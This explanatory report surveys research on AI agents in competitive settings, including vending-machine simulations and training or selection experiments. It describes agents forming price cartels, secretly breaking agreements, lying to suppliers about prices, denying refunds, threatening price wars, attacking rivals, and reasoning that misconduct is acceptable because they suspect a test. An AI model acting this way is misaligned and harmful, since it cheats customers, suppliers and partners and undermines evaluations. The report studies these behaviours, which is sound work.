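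Opus 5 started wholesaling without being told to. TechFeed reports that it offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Accepting would have lowered a rival's costs, and both machines would have charged customers more. The offer is therefore better described as a price agreement, with the discount as payment for joining, than as an attempt to raise rivals' costs.

The evidence about Opus 4.6 is also ambiguous. According to Inc., a business magazine, Andon Labs accused it of deceiving other players and taking advantage of one in difficulty. Selling overpriced stock to a rival with an empty machine raises that rival's costs, but the rival agreed to the price and may still be better off than if it had nothing to sell. This is hard bargaining unless the seller caused the shortage or lied about where else to buy.

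Undercutting a rival is ordinary competition, even when the rival is short of stock or money, because customers pay less. It becomes predatory pricing only if the agent sells at a loss to drive the rival out, and the rules make that difficult. An agent that kept its $500 and sold nothing could still pay the $2 daily fee for 250 days. By then more than two-thirds of the year would be gone, leaving the attacker little time to recover its losses.

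Even so, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war to make a competitor called Eastport restore its old, higher prices. It warned that its own side had deeper reserves and that Eastport "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". If the threat worked, Opus 4.8 would avoid the losses of a price war.

### Price agreements and broken promises

In the conduct that Andon Labs described, agents in the Arena colluded more often than they tried to weaken one another. In February Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and recruited all three of its competitors, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 joined a price cartel and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. If a can costs the agent $1 and used to sell for $2, the increase raises its margin from $1 to $1.68, so it earns more unless it loses over 40 per cent of its sales.

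Fable 5 started every price agreement in its five Arena games. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its invitations, while GPT-5.5 accepted none. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, a difference that chance would produce about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent other agents roughly six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to form cartels, but the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high.

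The reward makes collusion attractive but does not determine whether an agent colludes. Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times in four games and rejected it every time, Andon Labs reports. If the two models were equally willing to collude, their games would split this way only about once in 200 times. But they also faced different competitors, and Opus 5's may have been more willing to collude. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, suggested a minimum price itself.

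A price agreement, like the fruit pickers' slow work, benefits the competitors who join it, but in this case at the customers' expense. Relative performance pay would weaken the motive to collude. If an agreement adds $1,000 to each of two agents' balances, each earns $1,000 more under an absolute reward, but nothing more if paid only for its lead over the other. So an employer who switched from relative to absolute rewards to prevent sabotage could get more collusion if the agents sold in the same market.

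Colluding agents can still cheat one another. TechFeed reports that in the July games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 once abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't tell it for a week, while both of Kimi's competitors kept undercutting it.

Keeping a price cut secret matters because a rival that knows about it can match it. Suppose two machines sell 20 cans a day between them, each can costs $1, and both agents have agreed to charge $2.68. Each sells ten cans and makes $16.80 a day. If one secretly drops its price by a cent and takes all the customers, it makes $33.40 a day. Over a week, it gains about $116 at the expense of its rival, which loses about $118.

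Competition authorities nonetheless want cartel members to break their agreements. GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had proposed, according to Vending Times. The lower price benefits customers, and the deception only keeps the victim from lowering its price as well. A count of broken agreements therefore measures how far other agents can trust a model, not how much it harms the market.

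The agents that declined to collude had different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion". Opus 4.8 seemed more worried about punishment. It turned down one offer as "risky and probably against the rules". Another time, it noticed that agents had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, decided no rule forbade coordinating prices, and went ahead. An explicit ban might have stopped it, but probably only while it believed somebody would enforce the ban.

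### Lies that need no rival

Much of the misconduct in Andon Labs' posts hurt suppliers or customers and did not involve competitors. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21 per cent and presented the results as a former distributor's prices. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent discount from one supplier by pretending to be a loyal, exclusive customer.

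Both of these Opus 5.5 examples come from solo runs, where the agent had no competitors. The lies lowered the agent's own costs, which is neither sabotage nor raising rivals' costs. They might help an agent undercut competitors later, but so would honest bargaining.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it when it wrote, or if its reasoning shows it invented the number. This avoids mistaking poor memory for dishonesty. By this standard, GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals, and its notes included a policy of concealing duplicate shipments.

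### Whether misconduct paid

GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 became the best-known evidence that an agent can succeed without dirty tricks. Blockchain News reports that GPT-5.5 dealt fairly with suppliers and customers, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. However, GPT-5.5 had taken part in some price cartels.

Other results are mixed on whether dishonesty helps a model win. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 fixed prices but showed none of the earlier models' deception, and it lost to Opus 4.7. Fable 5 showed some of that deception again and lost to Opus 4.8. In July the model that broke the most agreements finished a close second, and the model that broke the fewest finished a distant last. In September GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and won three of the four games.

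Differences in skill explain several of these results better than differences in honesty. Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left its machine mostly empty and refused to lower the price of Coke that wasn't selling. Opus 4.7 also got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, though lies may have helped with that.

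Fable 5's cartels may even have helped GPT-5.5. It never joined them, so it could undercut their members' prices, as firms outside a cartel normally can.

The evidence that lying to suppliers helped is stronger, because the discounts followed directly from the lies. But lying was not necessary for success. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo balance in September, $15,515, and Andon Labs says the model never lied.

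Four games are too few to settle which model is best. If the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three of the four games about a third of the time. GPT-6 Sol's lead is more convincing than its win count alone, because it finished more than $2,400 ahead on average and had also earned the most of the three when playing alone. The gap of about $400 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 is much less informative, because Opus 5's solo average has a margin of error of about $2,100.

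Quotations from the agents' reasoning are weaker evidence still. One agent's year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so four games with three agents each would produce 36,000 to 72,000 at that rate. A reader looking for alarming remarks will find some among that many messages. Andon Labs' counts of cartels per game are more useful because they include the games in which no cartel formed. To find out whether misconduct is profitable, Andon Labs could run the same model against the same opponents with and without email between competitors, then compare the model's balances.

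### Agents that suspected a test

Several models realised that the customers and suppliers were not real. Opus 4.8 reasoned that price coordination "is allowed in this sim", and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". Fable 5 also called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

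Deceiving an opponent in a game is not always dishonest. Poker players can bluff without anyone concluding that they would cheat a supplier, because they have all agreed to rules that allow bluffing. The published solo prompt, however, describes a job and does not invite the agent to lie. TechFeed reports that Petersson answered the defence that deception is acceptable in a game by saying no one has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. A model that mistook a real company's customers for simulated ones might refuse them refunds too.

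The same difficulty affects tests in which models behave well. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had reported a few days before the July results that Opus 5 was the least deceptive of its recent models. Anthropic used standard audits, while the Arena agents spent a simulated year trying to make money. If the model behaves differently in the two settings, both results can be correct, but neither reliably predicts what it would do in a third.

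Suspicion can also hurt a model's performance. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in the solo test in November. The model recalled the paper about the test, including how the simulation calculates sales from prices. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it questioned whether the businesses it dealt with were real. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

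## AI agents trained or selected by comparison with rivals

Kanchi's agents were told in their instructions that their reward depended on their lead over a peer. A developer can also make such comparisons without telling the agent, by scoring its attempts against one another in training or by keeping only the agents that do better than the rest.

### Scoring attempts against one another

Reinforcement learning makes a model's better attempts at a task more likely and its worse attempts less likely. Under group relative policy optimisation, a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its mathematics model, the model attempts the same question several times and each attempt gets a score that depends on the others. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula as

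attempt's score = (its reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards vary. If four attempts earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.35 and the best attempt scores 1.41. If the other three had earned 0, the same attempt would have scored 1.73. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the score as "the relative value of a completion to its peers".

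DeepSeek wanted to avoid training a second network to predict the reward, so it used the group's mean reward instead. The mean also adjusts for the question's difficulty, much as comparing workers removes the effect of luck they share. When a model makes eight attempts at a question, a correct attempt scores 2.65 if it is the only one and 0.38 if seven are correct.

Although this training is a form of relative performance pay, it normally gives a model no reason to sabotage. The attempts are independent, as *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) notes in describing how to train a language model to play Go. One attempt cannot change another's reward, so it can improve its score only by earning a higher reward. This training therefore does not explain why some models that Yadav and colleagues tested withheld information from their peers.

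Attempts that shared an environment, such as a server, could affect one another's rewards. With G attempts, the top half of the formula equals

(G − 1)/G × (own reward − average reward of the others)

Apart from the constant at the front, this is Kanchi's reward at λ = 1, where only the lead counts. Suppose four attempts on one server would each earn 0.5, but one disrupts the others, which lowers its own reward to 0.4 and each of theirs to 0.2. The disruptive attempt then scores 1.73, so training would make the disruption more likely even though it reduced the attempt's own reward. If training instead compared each reward with a fixed expectation of 0.5, the same attempt would fall short by 0.1, and training would discourage it.

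The disruptive attempt scores as much for a lead of 0.2 as the earlier one did for a lead of 1, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. In versions of the method that leave out this division, the disruptive attempt would score only 0.15, compared with 0.75 for the earlier one, but training would still reinforce it. The scores in a group always add up to zero, so a developer could not tell from them that disruption was making every attempt worse. The developer can remove the problem by giving each attempt its own copy of the server.

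### Surviving by harming others more

Developers also compare whole agents, keep the most successful and build new versions from them. Economists have studied a similar process among firms. According to a conjecture named after Milton Friedman, competition selects firms that behave as if they maximised profit. Schaffer (1989) showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that this can be wrong when firms are large enough to affect one another. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if its behaviour costs its competitors even more, it is still more likely to survive than they are.

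Schaffer calls this behaviour spiteful, but the firm need not enjoy or even intend the harm. Selection would favour a habit that harms rivals even if the firm had picked it up by accident.

Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, sets out the condition formally. A new strategy can spread if it earns more than the average of all the other players. If everyone starts with the same payoff, an act that costs its author c therefore succeeds when it lowers the others' average by more than c. If there are N − 1 rivals and only one of them is harmed, losing d, their average falls by d/(N − 1). The act survives if

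d > (N − 1) × c

For an act that costs its author 10:

| Agents in the population | Loss the single victim must exceed |
|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 190 |
| 101 | 1,000 |

Adding rivals weakens the case for sabotage here as it does in promotion contests, except when a single act harms every rival equally.

The two firms whose owners hired aggressive managers also illustrate selection. Each makes 40 units at a cost of $20 per unit and earns a profit of $1,600. If one firm raises its output to 50, its profit falls to $1,500, but its rival's falls to $1,200. A process that copies the more profitable firm will therefore copy the higher output. It will keep favouring more output until both firms make 60 units and earn no profit. Managers paid only for their lead over the rival reached the same result.

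Ireland shows that outsiders weaken this effect. Suppose firms compete in pairs, each pair in its own market, but copy successful behaviour from any market. Applying Ireland's condition to the example gives these stable outcomes:

| Firms in the population | Output per firm | Price ($) | Profit per firm ($) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 | 45 | 50 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 40.7 | 58.57 | 1,570 |
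| Very many | 40 | 60 | 1,600 |

With four firms, when one harms its direct competitor, the two in the other market lose nothing, so the average profit of the other three falls by only a third of the competitor's loss. The result is the same as paying each manager the firm's profit minus a third of its competitor's. An agent therefore has less to gain from harming the few agents it meets if its developer compares it with many agents in other environments.

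The attacker also has to stay in business. In one of Ireland's examples, the attacker loses 1, its direct competitor loses 10, and two firms elsewhere each earn 2. The attacker does better than the other three firms' average of −2. But if losses mean bankruptcy, firms elsewhere are unlikely to copy it.

### Fighting over apples

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) that agents can learn to harm rivals even when their reward contains no comparison. They put two agents in a simple video game called Gathering. An agent earned one point for each apple it collected, and the apples grew back after a while. It could also fire a beam at the other agent. Two hits removed that agent from the game for a time but earned no points.

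The agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. In both cases, an agent had more to gain from having the apples to itself. When apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all, even agents that weighted future rewards heavily did not learn to attack.

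Larger networks learned to attack more. Leibo and colleagues explain that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, where two wolves hunted together, larger networks cooperated more, because cooperation was the harder skill in that game. In both games, the extra capacity helped agents learn a difficult behaviour that was rewarded.

Agents in Gathering harmed their rivals directly, but they knew nothing except the game. Later researchers put language models in similar situations. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave two agents 20 units of energy each and no food. Every step used up energy, and an agent that ran out died. Each agent could share its energy or kill the other and take what it had, and the instructions set no goal.

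GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in half. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. When the prompt called the situation a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent. All these percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so each model may have had only six trials. If so, chance alone would produce a change as large as the one in GPT-4o's attack rate about one time in twelve.

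In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used Gathering again, with ten agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program to control all ten and revised it three times based on the results. When the feedback was only the average reward, the programs had elaborate rules for combat, which wasted moves. When it also included measures such as how equally the agents shared the apples, the programs divided the territory and never attacked.

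The peaceful programs collected only slightly more apples. Gemini's average rose from 4.58 to 4.59 per step and Claude's from 3.47 to 3.53. All ten agents also ran the same program, and the models had this information, so attacks could not give one program an advantage over another. The fighting harmed rivals, but it looks more like poor planning than sabotage.

Training can also make language models less cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that initially cooperative models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit their partners in two-player games, harming the other player as in Gathering. A method that accounts for how the other player learns produced higher joint payoffs while still protecting the models from greedy opponents.

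### Training on whatever wins an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. For each product, election candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority chose and discarded the other. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

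The table shows the results of the second version. GPT-4o judged how often the messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation.

| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | False content before | False content after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
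| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False content increased in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Llama won more social media contests while spreading less disinformation, so winning did not depend on lying. Qwen misrepresented products more often but sold barely more of them.

The 6.3 per cent gain in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in El and Zou's abstract come from different versions of the training. The version of Llama with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products only 5.7 per cent more often. The gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers to people, who preferred Llama's sales pitches after training to those from before it in 520 of 925 cases.

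Both messages in a contest promoted the same product or candidate, and neither could alter the other, so the harm fell on the audience. In a real market, a model that learned to deceive customers would take sales from an honest competitor, but El and Zou did not measure this. The election messages came closer to sabotage because some trained models attacked the "radical progressive left", much as negative advertising attacks a political rival.

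### Evolution in a market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026), Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues used bankruptcy instead of training to select agents. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their instructions, answered an arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. They started with 1,000 units of money and received 100 for every answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

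One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer. The other accepted wrong answers but charged agents one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. In a third version, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced two agents at random each round to see how rewriting alone would change the agents.

| Averages over ten runs | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
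|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per round lost 209 units per round and went bankrupt in the fifth, while one that wrote 160 tokens lasted until the seventeenth. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" therefore spread. In eight of the ten runs, all the surviving instructions descended from a single original agent. Accuracy collapsed because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully.

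The agents could not have planned this result, because none of them knew the payment rules or received any feedback. They also had no way to reduce one another's balances, so no habit of harming rivals could evolve. The harm fell on customers, who received wrong answers. If agents had been able to attack one another, Schaffer's condition suggests that attacking a single rival would have spread only if the victim lost more than 19 times as much as the attacker. That figure is only a guide, because Pilgrim and colleagues copied the five most profitable agents instead of every agent above the average.

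Selection can also favour cooperation. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which the better half of the agents in a donation game survived each generation. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o.

### The price war that models did not learn

The second October study, *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), applied group-relative training to agents that set prices in a market with two sellers. Tran and Yu compared eight separate sessions of the market, so an agent did not score better simply because its competitor earned less. Most of the models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards.

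Agents learned different pricing strategies depending on the competitor they trained against. Agents trained against copies of themselves learned to add a fixed margin to their costs. Those trained against a program that copied their last price kept prices high, because the program would copy any cut. Those trained against a program that repeatedly undercut them learned to match its cuts.

After the last two kinds of training, agents paired with copies of themselves usually charged about twice their costs and earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Tran and Yu then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price by 10 per cent. Agents trained against the copying program did not react, so the cut was profitable. Agents trained against the undercutting program matched the cut, which made it unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

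In training, harming the competitor would have earned an agent even more than matching did, by about one period's competitive profit. If the agent answered the undercutting program with a very low price, the program stopped undercutting for ten periods. No model learned to start this price war unaided. In roughly 40,000 opportunities per training run, the models tried it between 5 and 23 times, too rarely for training to reinforce it.

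Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the agents' answers with a price war and trained the models as if they had chosen it. All four runs of the main model learned to use the price war, and did so in 30 to 58 per cent of their own answers. An incentive to harm a rival may therefore have little effect in training until the model tries the harmful act often enough to learn that it is rewarded. Simple learning programs that tried every price found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed 30 times as much experience.

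Customers bore most of the harm because they paid the high prices. The price war would have harmed the competitor and benefited customers while it lasted.

### People and models in a development race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared language models with 340 people in a simulated race between two AI companies. In each round, each company chose to develop safely and advance by 1, or unsafely and advance by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

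| Payoff per round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Company chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Company chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Unsafe choices also created a risk that the winner would lose everything. In the riskiest version, the probability of this loss was 90 per cent times the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

If both companies choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, it wins the whole prize but runs a 10 per cent risk of losing everything, so it earns about 99 on average. Its rival earns 8.6. A single Unsafe choice therefore raises the company's earnings by about 40 points and lowers its rival's by about 50. This is not sabotage in the usual sense, because the company gets ahead by moving faster and has no separate way to slow its rival down. The game does not include harm to anyone outside the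 race, although such harm is the main reason to worry about unsafe AI development.

In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 per cent for three Gemini models. People varied much more than copies of one model, so a model with a similar average could still behave differently from them. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

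People's choices depended most on their opponent's last move, and they were more likely to choose Unsafe after the opponent had. Claude Sonnet 5's choices also depended most on the opponent's last move, whereas GPT-5-nano's depended more on who was ahead. When models were told how much they liked risk, the share of Unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher under the boldest of six descriptions than under the most cautious, depending on the model. A separate test of people's attitude to risk predicted almost nothing about how they played.

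The models may not have understood the race well enough for their choices to reveal a strategy. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in Qwen2.5-7B, which is older and smaller than the models in the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted the state of the race after another move only 22 per cent of the time and correctly calculated the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time.
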